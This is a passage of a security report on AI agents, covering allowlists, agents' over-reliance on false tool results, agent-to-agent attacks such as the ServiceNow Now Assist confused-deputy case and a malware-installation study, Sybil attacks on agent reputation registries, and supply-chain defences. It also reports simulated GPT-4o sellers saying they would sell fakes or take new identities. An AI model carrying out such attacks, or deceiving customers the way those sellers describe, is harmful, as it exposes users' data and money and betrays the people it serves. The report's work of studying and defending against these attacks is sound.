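Lists of approved domains tend to grow because removing a domain that an agent needs breaks something and draws complaints, while leaving an unneeded one disrupts nothing. An unneeded entry can stay on the list after the project it served has ended, and even after the domain's registration has expired.

Each entry should therefore have a stated purpose and a person responsible for it. Salesforce lets administrators describe an approved address, limit it to certain kinds of content, and switch it off temporarily, which is an easy way to check whether anything still depends on it. PromptArmor recommends disallowing images unless an agent needs them from that domain, and approving exact addresses instead of groups of addresses.

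Someone also has to check who owns the approved domains. Under the .com timetable described earlier, a lapsed name normally stays unavailable to strangers for at least 35 days, so a monthly check would usually catch it in time, though some registrars auction names sooner. The company can then renew the domain if it's its own, or remove it from the approved list if it's someone else's. An expiry check won't reveal an ordinary sale; detecting one requires looking for changes in ownership or hosting.

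For each approved service, the reviewer needs to know whether it forwards requests, fetches outside addresses or accepts uploads. These answers can change whenever the service adds a feature. Lan and colleagues recommend following redirects to their destination as well as checking the first domain.

The list of approved domains may also apply to more than agents. TechNadu notes that an address on Salesforce's list is approved throughout the customer's Salesforce system. An administrator who approves a site so that employees can see its images may therefore also be letting agents send data to it. Administrators have to consider this risk whenever they approve a site, or keep a separate list for agents where the software allows it.

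Customers can review only some of the domains an agent may contact. In ForcedLeak, EchoLeak, CamoLeak and the ChatGPT case, the vendor had approved the domain or service that failed, so it would not have been on the customer's own list.

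## How readily do agents believe the tools and agents they consult?

An allowlist controls which sources an agent can contact, but an approved source can still return a wrong answer. People usually give less weight to a source that has misled them before, or look for a second opinion when an answer seems odd, but models often do neither. They can follow false results as readily as they followed popularity counts in the music experiment. Some recent models do much better when given clear evidence of how reliable a source is.

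### An agent that copied its tool

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, asked agents to sort academic papers into 40 subjects. One tool was a graph neural network, a program that predicts a paper's subject from its text and its citation links to other papers. The researchers compared an agent using this network with the network alone, an agent that could look up the subjects of linked papers, and an agent that had only the paper's title and abstract.

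The table shows how often each arrangement chose the right subject with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the main test. The columns group papers by how many of their linked papers shared their subject.

| Arrangement | Under 30% shared | 30–70% shared | 70% or more shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the network | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| Network alone | 30% | 44% | 71% |
| Agent with the lookup tool | 13% | 40% | 81% |
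| Agent with text only | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Best of the three agents' answers, chosen with hindsight | 41% | 62% | 93% |

The agent with the network gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. This was reasonable, because the network did much better than the agent could from the text alone. But a score was also available to indicate when the network's prediction was likely to be wrong, and in 83% of cases the agent made only one call, read the prediction and stopped.

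Larger models deferred more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the network about 60% of the time, one with 3 billion 97% and one with 7 billion 98%. In the last group of papers, the gap between the agent and the best answer chosen with hindsight grew from 12 points with the 3-billion model to 22 with the 7-billion one. Wang and Vemuri call this gap the "cost of deference". The term overstates the agent's fault, because the agent with the network didn't have the lookup tool and no real system can choose with hindsight.

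These were all small models from an older family, and their instructions told them to consult tools before answering. Two other small models, from Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. They were right in 32% and 36% of cases, against 49% for the network, so copying it would have made them more accurate. Wang and Vemuri found no reliable rule for when an agent should disagree. One simple rule raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the last group of papers but slightly lowered it overall. The best of the more complex rules raised overall accuracy from 48% to 54%, while choosing the best answer with hindsight would have achieved 66%.

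### False results from everyday tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with more familiar tools. They altered web search results, document summaries written by another agent, and the output of calculations run as code, then checked whether the false content appeared in the model's final answer. The table gives the averages for the more plausible errors. The last column covers only tasks that the model had got right without the tool.

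| Tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it despite being right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey, instead.

Changing an answer after a search can be reasonable, because a model's knowledge may be out of date and several of the altered results could support the same false answer. Arithmetic is a cleaner test. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but accepted a false result on about 50% to 60% of those they had solved.

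Larger models generally accepted fewer false results, unlike in Wang and Vemuri's study, but they still accepted some. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 all adopted false content about half the time. Yet Opus 4.8 rarely followed poisoned tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious instructions may still accept a false claim that contains no instructions.

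Yang and colleagues also tested whether models discount poor sources. They labelled search results with a source or a reliability rating and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted false content 72.4% of the time from results labelled as coming from Wikipedia and 71.1% from those labelled as coming from X. The rate was 70.3% with a "Low" reliability label and 74.9% with a "High" one. The models responded to the rating, but far too weakly to protect a user.

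How a result arrived could matter much more. The same six models accepted 40.2% of false calculations from the code tool, but only 1.8% of those the user supplied. The models may have trusted the tool more, but the two situations also differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to a tool.

Some agents passed on false answers even though their written reasoning identified a problem. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers with false content included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse.

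An agent can do worse with a misleading tool than with no tool at all. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o questions that required facts from several web pages. On a 100-point measure of how well its answers matched the correct ones, it scored 65.8 with accurate search results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 with consistently misleading results. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered most of its score when only the early results were wrong. These are older models, but the recovery suggests that a second, independent source can help even an agent that believes the first one. But the agent may not look for a second source, because *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search tend to make agents severely overconfident.

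### What models do with a track record

Most search results come with no record of how often the source has been right. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) supplied such a record in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. They first asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

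The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one predictor. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials. The models still favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, for example, they bet on it in 69.9% of trials. The smaller models often chose the algorithm even when the human had the better record. When the researchers presented both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the bias.

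The researchers obtained their main results in mid-2024 from models including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. In January 2026 they repeated the work with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The average difference in trust ratings was close to zero, and models that rated one side higher more often favoured the algorithm. The models also bet on the better predictor much more reliably, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was of borderline statistical significance. The original finding therefore provides little evidence about current models, except that their attitudes to a source can change or even reverse within two years.

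*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), the most recent test, measures how well models use evidence about a partner. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. The scenarios specify how the partner behaves and the downside of each choice, so the researchers could calculate the best decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

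Those models often checked too much. In 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046. Sonnet also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, a slightly more expensive first choice would have provided useful evidence about which partner to rely on later. Sonnet made that choice once, and Sol made it all 15 times.

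These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because Chu and Huang told the models how often a partner might fail and what a mistake would cost, whereas an agent that reads a search result or calls an unfamiliar tool rarely knows either. Sol's score suggests that better information about reliability would help at least some models.

### Requests from other agents

Other agents can supply instructions as well as facts. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. Seventeen did so when a user asked directly, 15 in response to text in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three models that resisted the document but complied with the agent's request.

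The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. They counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often each kind of request worked. The agent that received the request may also have complied because its only job was to carry out what the first agent asked. Models don't always favour other agents, either. In the trust games in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to humans than to agents.

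An agent's role can be enough to cause harm, as a ServiceNow case shows. Many companies run their help desks on ServiceNow's software, and its Now Assist agents can handle requests and call on one another for help. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, disclosed that a user with few permissions could exploit this cooperation. In its test, an administrator asked a simple agent to process a help-desk ticket written by such a user. The agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied confidential information from another ticket to where the user could read it. In other tests the agents emailed data out and gave a user administrator rights.

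This was a confused deputy attack that involved a second agent. The agents had the administrator's permissions, although the instruction came from the user who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow put the agents on the same team and made them discoverable to one another by default, so one agent could get help from another without any evidence that the request was legitimate.

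ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw that AppOmni had found in its agents, and CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the fix. Customers have to manage the team settings themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties on separate teams and requiring a person to approve powerful actions.

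### Agents that describe their own abilities

ServiceNow's agents belonged to one company, but an agent that searches a public registry has to choose among unfamiliar agents, mostly by what their providers say they can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only an average price for any car. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average further.

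Mittal's model has two types of agent. A reliable one completes a task correctly with probability r_H, and an unreliable one with the lower probability r_L. If λ is the share of reliable agents, a caller who can't tell them apart can expect only the average success rate, λ × r_H + (1 − λ) × r_L. Advertising is free, so an unreliable agent's provider can copy a reliable agent's description, and callers learn nothing from the description. A provider who spends money on reliability then earns no more than one who doesn't. Providers have no reason to spend it, so λ falls to zero and every agent succeeds only with probability r_L.

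This can happen without lying, since a provider may overestimate its agent. Mittal is especially concerned about answers that are fluent, confident and wrong, because the caller sees no error message and the protocol has no place to state how often a tool succeeds.

The proposed remedy, the Trust Layer, would work on top of MCP and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Each provider would publish a measured success rate, such as 91% on a named test, with supporting evidence and an expiry date. A caller could first give the agent a task with a known answer, or rely on an outside tester whose results others can reproduce. The system would also record past results and require new evidence whenever the provider changed the underlying model, although such records have their own problems where new identities are easy to create.

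Overclaiming is unprofitable when keeping up the false claim through tests and later penalties costs a provider more than the claim brings in. If passing as reliable brings in an extra $100 a month, the tests and penalties would have to cost an overclaimer more than that. They also have to be cheap for honest providers, or reliability won't pay.

Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which r_L is 0.55, r_H is 0.92 and half the providers start by investing in reliability. Without the Trust Layer, the success rate fell to 0.55 within a few rounds. With c set at 1.5 times g, it stayed near 0.92 and 58% of providers invested. The simulation used no language models and Mittal chose all the numbers, so it doesn't show that any real registry behaves this way. The basic model also leaves out real callers' ability to notice some failures and switch to another agent.

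The remedy is better suited to incompetent agents than to malicious ones. The mail tool postmark-mcp, for example, would have passed any test of whether it could send email. A thief may also gain far more from stolen passwords than an overclaiming provider earns in fees, and c would have to exceed the thief's gain.

### How errors build up along a chain

An agent that accepts a job may pass part of it to another agent, which may do the same. If each hand-over succeeds with probability r, and errors are independent, a chain of n hand-overs succeeds with probability rⁿ. In Mittal's example, three agents that are each right 85% of the time are together right only about 61% of the time. Even if each hand-over is 95% reliable, a chain of five succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

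Checking every step makes the chain more reliable. If the checks correct a share v of the errors, the chain succeeds with probability (r + v × (1 − r))ⁿ. When they correct half the errors, each step becomes 97.5% reliable, and the five-step chain is right about 88% of the time.

Checks may correct fewer than half the errors. Yang and colleagues' most effective instruction for the code tool told agents to verify conflicting results. It reduced the share of false results that agents accepted by about a quarter, from 40.2% to 30.4%. If checks corrected a quarter of the errors in the chain, the chain would be right about 83% of the time.

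All these figures assume that mistakes at different steps are independent, but agents that run on the same or similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. If all five failed on the same 5% of jobs, the chain would be right 95% of the time without any checks, so the simple formula can be too pessimistic. But a checker with the same weaknesses would miss the errors too, and adding more like it would help little. A check that uses different evidence, such as comparing an invoice's order number with the client's own records, is more likely to catch them.

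## Can ratings keep agents honest when identities are cheap?

Checking an agent's work can catch a mistake after it happens. Ratings from past customers could also discourage cheating, because an agent with bad ratings loses future business. But this threat is weaker when a new identity costs only a few cents, because the agent can return under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

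Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, in the early days of online forums and auction sites. One of their examples is a woman who told false stories to an online support group for people with eating disorders. When the members found out, she moved to another group and started again.

In the model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of the name they are facing. After every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

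If players can't change their names, they can all cooperate in every round as long as they agree to punish anyone who breaks the rules. The offender's partner in the next round cheats them, and the offender must accept this to return to good standing. A player who breaks the rules gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1). Breaking the rules therefore brings no net gain on average if the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game for that next round.

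This rule fails when names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first. This gives players a reason to keep a good name, but honest newcomers get cheated too. It also lowers the combined score, since the veteran gains 2 points and the newcomer loses 1, for a total of 1, while two cooperators would have produced 2.

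The players could trust every newcomer without making them earn it first if everyone agreed to stop cooperating forever after the first offence. But a single malicious act or mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that if even a small share of players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. A registry with free identities therefore can't both trust unknown agents and fully deter dishonest ones, whatever rating formula it uses.

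"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers two solutions. A registry could charge an entry fee and trust anyone who pays, but this would exclude honest people who expect to earn little, such as a hobbyist sharing a free tool. Or an authority could give each person a single pseudonym for each community that could not be replaced or linked to their real name. This would protect privacy and still make the record permanent, but the authority would have to make sure that nobody applied twice.

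### One owner, many names

A year later, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed how hard it is, without a central authority, to stop someone from applying twice. A service that can't see who is behind each name could ask every applicant to prove that they have their own computer, for example by solving a difficult puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant could pass as 100 applicants. If the service tests applicants at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of names.

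Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If each newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three false names accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like.

Douceur also points out that many systems implicitly rely on an outside authority. For example, a service that recognises members by domain name depends on the organisations that allocate domains. The official MCP registry relies on such authorities too, but its ownership checks don't stop one person from registering many names.

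An owner with many names can also prepare for being caught cheating by building several reputations at once. After losing one, the owner can switch to a spare rather than start again from nothing. Zenity found hundreds of empty skill names on public registries, which may have been an early stage of such a plan.

### When does cheating pay?

A simplified formula, offered here only as an illustration, shows how these factors combine. Cheating pays when

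G > c + S + π(δ + δ² + … + δ^T).

G is what the owner gains by cheating once, beyond the profit from honest work in that period. The right-hand side is the owner's loss from cheating, which consists of the cost of a new identity (c), any forfeited deposit (S), and the profit missed while rebuilding a reputation. The normal profit per period is π, and rebuilding takes T periods. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The formula assumes that customers always discover the cheating and that the agent earns nothing until it has rebuilt its reputation.

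Suppose an agent earns 100 per period, its owner could gain 500 by cheating, a new identity costs 5, and δ is 0.99.

| Periods to rebuild | Deposit | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 952 | 500 | Honesty |
| 6 | 0 | 584 | 500 | Honesty |
| 5 | 0 | 490 | 500 | Cheating |
| 1 | 0 | 104 | 500 | Cheating |
| 1 | 400 | 504 | 500 | Honesty |

Without a deposit, honesty is more profitable than cheating only if rebuilding a reputation takes at least six periods. An owner with a spare identity ready could resume business after one period, so nearly all the incentive to stay honest would have to come from the deposit.

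Cheating becomes more attractive if customers might not notice it. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss in the first row falls to 476 and cheating becomes profitable. The deposit in the last row would have to rise from 400 to about 900 to deter cheating. Customers are especially likely to miss theft by a tool that otherwise works properly, as postmark-mcp did.

The long time needed to rebuild a reputation also doesn't deter someone who expects a big enough gain. Whoever controlled the Jia Tan account took more than two years to build a reputation and apparently considered the xz Utils backdoor worth losing it.

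### A better reputation can increase the temptation

In the illustration, the gain from cheating is fixed, but customers trust a reputable agent with more money, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* includes this effect in a fuller model, where each agent has a reputation level, F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1, and the business an agent attracts, v(F, M), rises with both. In the paper's numerical examples, v is √(F × M), so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.04 attracts a fifth of the maximum business.

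In each period, an agent handles an amount of money, v, and can either earn a fee f on each unit or steal a share θ of the total. If it steals, it forfeits its deposit, which equals a share κS of the money, and pays a fixed cost κR to recover. Its immediate payoff from cheating is therefore (θ − κS) × v − κR, and it enters the next period with a worse reputation.

A better reputation therefore gives an agent more money to steal and more future fees to lose. If reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when θ, the share of the money a cheat can steal, is greater than f/(1 − δ), the present value of earning the fee f on the same business forever with discount factor δ. In the paper's main numerical example, θ is 70% and the fee is 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the future fees are worth 120% of the money, so a better reputation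 makes honesty more attractive. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only 60%, so the most reputable agents are the most tempted to cheat.

In the second case, the paper's formula implies that an agent should work honestly until it attracts about 45% of the maximum business, then cheat. This strategy, reputation seeding, could be the most profitable even for an owner with no particular wish to harm anyone. Customers would see nothing wrong beforehand, because the agent would behave exactly like an honest one until it cheated.

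By the same formula, a deposit of 10% of the money handled would be enough to make honesty pay at every level of reputation. But a deposit also costs honest agents, who can't use the money for anything else. In the earlier illustration, a deposit of 400 would cost an honest owner about 4 per period out of a profit of 100. *Tempting the Agent* finds that larger deposits also make honest agents work less hard, because each extra customer becomes less profitable. It therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

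Forcing a cheating agent to start again with no reputation is generally a stronger deterrent than adding a bad rating to its record. A bad rating may barely change the average of an agent with a long history, so a cheat that keeps its old name can also keep much of its business. This result depends on the new name having no reputation. The model also leaves out false ratings and owners who run several agents at once, assumes that ratings respond accurately to an agent's behaviour, and uses no data from real markets.

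### What a public registry of agents looks like

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on all three up to May 13, 2026, including 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

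| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
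| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Hardly any of the ratings can be tied to a real transaction. Proof of payment is optional, and at most 0.6% of ratings on any blockchain include it. Real customers may leave it out, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there commonly accept. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way, but this can hardly account for most of them.

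The rules forbid an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. To look for such cases, the researchers grouped reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same account. A shared funding source is only a sign of possible Sybil activity, because honest strangers could have one if, for example, a company had set up wallets for its customers.

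The reviewers' behaviour makes it more likely that they were coordinating. In the largest groups, they moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times, and the 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain averaged 387 ratings each.

Some of this may not have been fraud. Some agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, so the researchers could compare their scores with and without the flagged ones. The flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, as self-promotion would, but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Many ratings on Base have labels such as "contractrisk", so some may come from programs that score large numbers of agents automatically. Even if these scores aren't fraudulent, they don't show how an agent treated its customers.

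### How little it takes to change a score

ERC-8004 puts almost no limit on the size of a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but most scores would still be easy to raise. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, an attacker can raise the average to t by adding n × (t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two more to reach 90. The study applied this formula to ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

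Plain average ratings are open to Sybil attacks, as the ERC-8004 standard warns, so its designers did not intend people to rely on them. They expected other services to decide which reviewers to count, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that this system for judging reviewers did not exist yet.

By the earlier formula, an owner on this registry has almost nothing to lose by cheating. Owners post no deposit that they could forfeit, and they can buy a new reputation almost immediately for a few cents. The gain is also tiny for now. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but anyone trying to make a living this way would have to cheat the customers of a great many such agents. The researchers did not look for customers who had lost money because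 of a false rating. If agents start handling larger sums and ratings stay this cheap, false ratings will become much more profitable.

The study recommends requiring each rating to refer to a verified payment or task. This would stop people from rating agents they have never used, but an owner could still pose as a customer and pay their own agent. The owner gets the money back, so the false rating costs little more than the transaction fees. The study therefore also recommends limiting the influence of each source of funds, so that opening more wallets doesn't give an owner more influence over ratings.

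### Would a language model cheat?

These arguments assume that an agent's owner decides whether to cheat. But a language model running a business by itself could decide to cheat without being instructed to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. The market lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran it five times under each set of rules.

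Sellers could make a good product for $4 and sell it for $8, or make a poor one for $2 and sell it for $3. They could also advertise a poor product as good and sell it for $8, earning $6 instead of the $4 they would earn on a good one. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller. From a certain round onward, a seller could clear its record.

The researchers regularly asked the sellers how they would behave in various situations. All of them said they would sell poor goods in a final round, after which their reputation would no longer matter. In 63.4% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity if bad reviews had ruined the old one.

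This is weaker evidence of planned cheating than it sounds, because the questions were hypothetical and offered two choices, one of them openly dishonest. For the question about a final round, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. The instructions also made profit the sellers' only objective and listed the extra profit from passing off poor goods as good ones.

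Each seller could afford to make either nine fakes per round, for a profit of $54, or four genuine good products, for a profit of $16. A seller that cared about nothing except profit would therefore have sold only fakes. But in the markets with ratings alone, fakes made up only about 13% of sales, an average of 45.8 out of 357 in each run.

But the ratings may not be why the sellers behaved well. The buyers had far more money than they needed to buy everything on offer, so every product sold regardless of its seller's ratings. The sellers had been told that a better rating might attract more buyers, and may have behaved well because they believed it. GPT-4o may also be reluctant to deceive customers even when told to maximise profit. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is a poor test of whether ratings keep sellers honest.

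In a second version of the market, sellers could guarantee a product by putting down a deposit, set at $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. If p is the chance of a challenge, a guaranteed fake earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, less than the honest profit of $4 when p is above 1/4. With deposits, fakes fell to 14.0 per run, or about 3% of sales, and sellers and buyers were both better off on average.

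This supports the case for deposits, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Lei and colleagues also ran markets in which sellers could talk to one another and received news of financial trouble. With ratings alone, these markets averaged fewer than ten fakes per run, which is fewer than markets with deposits averaged in the main experiment. When the news was about a price war, adding deposits made little difference (8.0 fakes per run against 9.8). All these results come from one older model and five runs per condition, and the researchers treat them as evidence of the effect's direction, not as precise estimates.

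The simulated deposits also had an advantage that real ones often lack, because every buyer learned the true quality immediately and every justified challenge succeeded. Real customers may not notice cheating, and if they complain, somebody has to decide who is right before the owner forfeits the deposit.

### A good record in the wrong skill

An agent with a genuine record can also mislead customers who rely on that record for a different kind of work. This is the problem of scope that Jøsang describes. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) asked whether agents should have a separate score for each skill.

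One study used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agents combined different language models and supporting software. Choosing the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 out of 1. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this by 0.041, to 0.784. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers picked the winners using the same results on which they scored them. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

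Separate scores also divide the evidence into smaller amounts. An agent may have completed hundreds of tasks but only two or three with a particular skill. One solution is to borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight, β. With one related skill, the estimated score is

(n₁ × s₁ + β × n₂ × s₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂),

where n₁ and s₁ are the number of tasks and average score in the skill that matters, and n₂ and s₂ are the same for the related skill.

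If β is 0.1, ten tasks in the related skill count as much as one in the skill that matters. But if the agent has never used the skill that matters, n₁ is zero, β cancels out, and the formula reduces to s₂. A single perfect result in the related skill then gives the agent a perfect estimated score in both skills.

Xia and Wang showed how borrowing evidence between skills can fail by adding an imaginary agent to the AppWorld data, with a perfect note-taking record and no ability to handle phone tasks. Because agents that were good at one of these skills were usually good at the other, the system treated the note-taking record as evidence of phone ability. It sent every phone task to the new agent, and the average score for those tasks fell by 0.94. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks that count would not have helped, because one was enough to mislead the system.

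The researchers eliminated the attack by stopping the system from borrowing evidence for an agent that had never attempted the skill being rated. This makes cheating harder but still possible, since an attacker can attempt a phone task, fail it, and become eligible for borrowed evidence again. By the formula above, an agent with one failed phone task would need nearly 160 perfect note-taking tasks to reach a score of 0.94.

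This attack doesn't require false ratings. AppWorld's software checks each result automatically, so the agent's record on note-taking tasks would be accurate. Better evidence of past performance, such as the measured success rates that Mittal proposes for agents' claims about their abilities, would therefore not prevent the attack unless customers also checked which tasks the evidence covered.

Xia and Wang don't claim that their method resists Sybil attacks. They cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula can be completely safe from such attacks if it treats all identities alike. A safer system has to give some identities more weight from the start, which again means relying on somebody to choose those identities.

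### Where identities last

Reputation works better when people can't easily replace their names, or have built up something they would hate to lose. Friedman and Resnick cite two early studies of eBay which suggest that negative comments reduced sellers' prices for at least some kinds of product, while positive comments had no clear effect. They also report that after a mix-up, one eBay seller sent a customer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. The seller evidently valued a clean record, but the story also shows how sellers can end up with better records than they deserve.

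Even a valuable record gives its owner less reason to behave well when they are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Owners who can sell an identity have a reason to protect its reputation until they leave, but the buyer then gets a reputation that somebody else earned, as the buyers of expired domains did. ERC-8004 allows owners to transfer their agents' identities, so a customer may be relying on a previous owner's record.

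A company that runs a marketplace can make identities last longer by checking business documents or payment details, and by refusing to readmit owners it has banned. These measures increase both the cost of a new identity and the rebuilding time in the earlier formula. Even without them, a large software company would lose most of its customers if it abandoned its well-known name, so its reputation is better evidence of its intentions than a new agent's ratings are.

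But the formula applies only when the person who cheats is also the one who loses the reputation. The intruders who put a backdoor in SolarWinds' software exploited the company's reputation. The risk of losing a reputation, however valuable, can't deter attackers who have hijacked someone else's.

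## Which defences hold up?

Because an attacker may be using someone else's reputation, agents need defences that work even if the attacker doesn't mind damaging it. The common defences check or limit different things, so each stops only some of the failures described so far.

| Defence | What it checks or limits | A failure it could have stopped | A failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
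| Publisher verification and signing | Who released the tool | postmark-mcp, if users had required proof that it came from Postmark | SolarWinds, which signed the altered update itself |
| Provenance | Which source code the tool came from | The fake Oura server, whose package didn't match its source code | Amazon Q, where the malicious code was in the official project |
| Pinning | Which version runs | The malicious update to postmark-mcp | AIR's skill, which took instructions from an outside page |
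| Curated registry | Who reviewed the tool | The malicious skill that stayed on ClawHub after JFrog exposed it | The cloned skills that Zenity found, which were harmless at first |
| Fresh approval after changes | Whether the user accepted the current version | A tool description rewritten after installation | The ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious from the start |
| Least privilege and isolation | How much harm is possible | Much of Cloudflare's loss through Drift | postmark-mcp, which needed access to the mail it stole |

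Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 kinds of attack on agents that use MCP. No single defence covered more than 34% of the list, or about eight attacks. They propose combining limits on permissions, signed tool definitions, tracking of where data goes, and rules enforced while the agent runs. The combination would cover 91% of the list, though they call that figure theoretical. Both percentages give every kind of attack equal weight, however common it is.

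### Who released it, and from what source?

A signature helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the package under their own name, and the signature would have been valid. To catch the impersonation, npm or the user's software would have had to check the signature against the real Postmark's identity. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group is still working on requirements for proving that a server is authentic.

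Knowing correctly who published a server can also lead users to expect too much of it. Anthropic maintains a set of reference MCP servers, but its *Security Policy* for them describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". Someone who installs one at work because of Anthropic's name is assuming a level of readiness that Anthropic has said the servers don't have.

Provenance records link a package to its source code, but somebody has to act when a record is missing. For example, npm accepted the malicious Nx releases, which had none. Once a project has started supplying provenance records, a registry could refuse any release without one. This might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because intruders who control a company's build process can produce false records.

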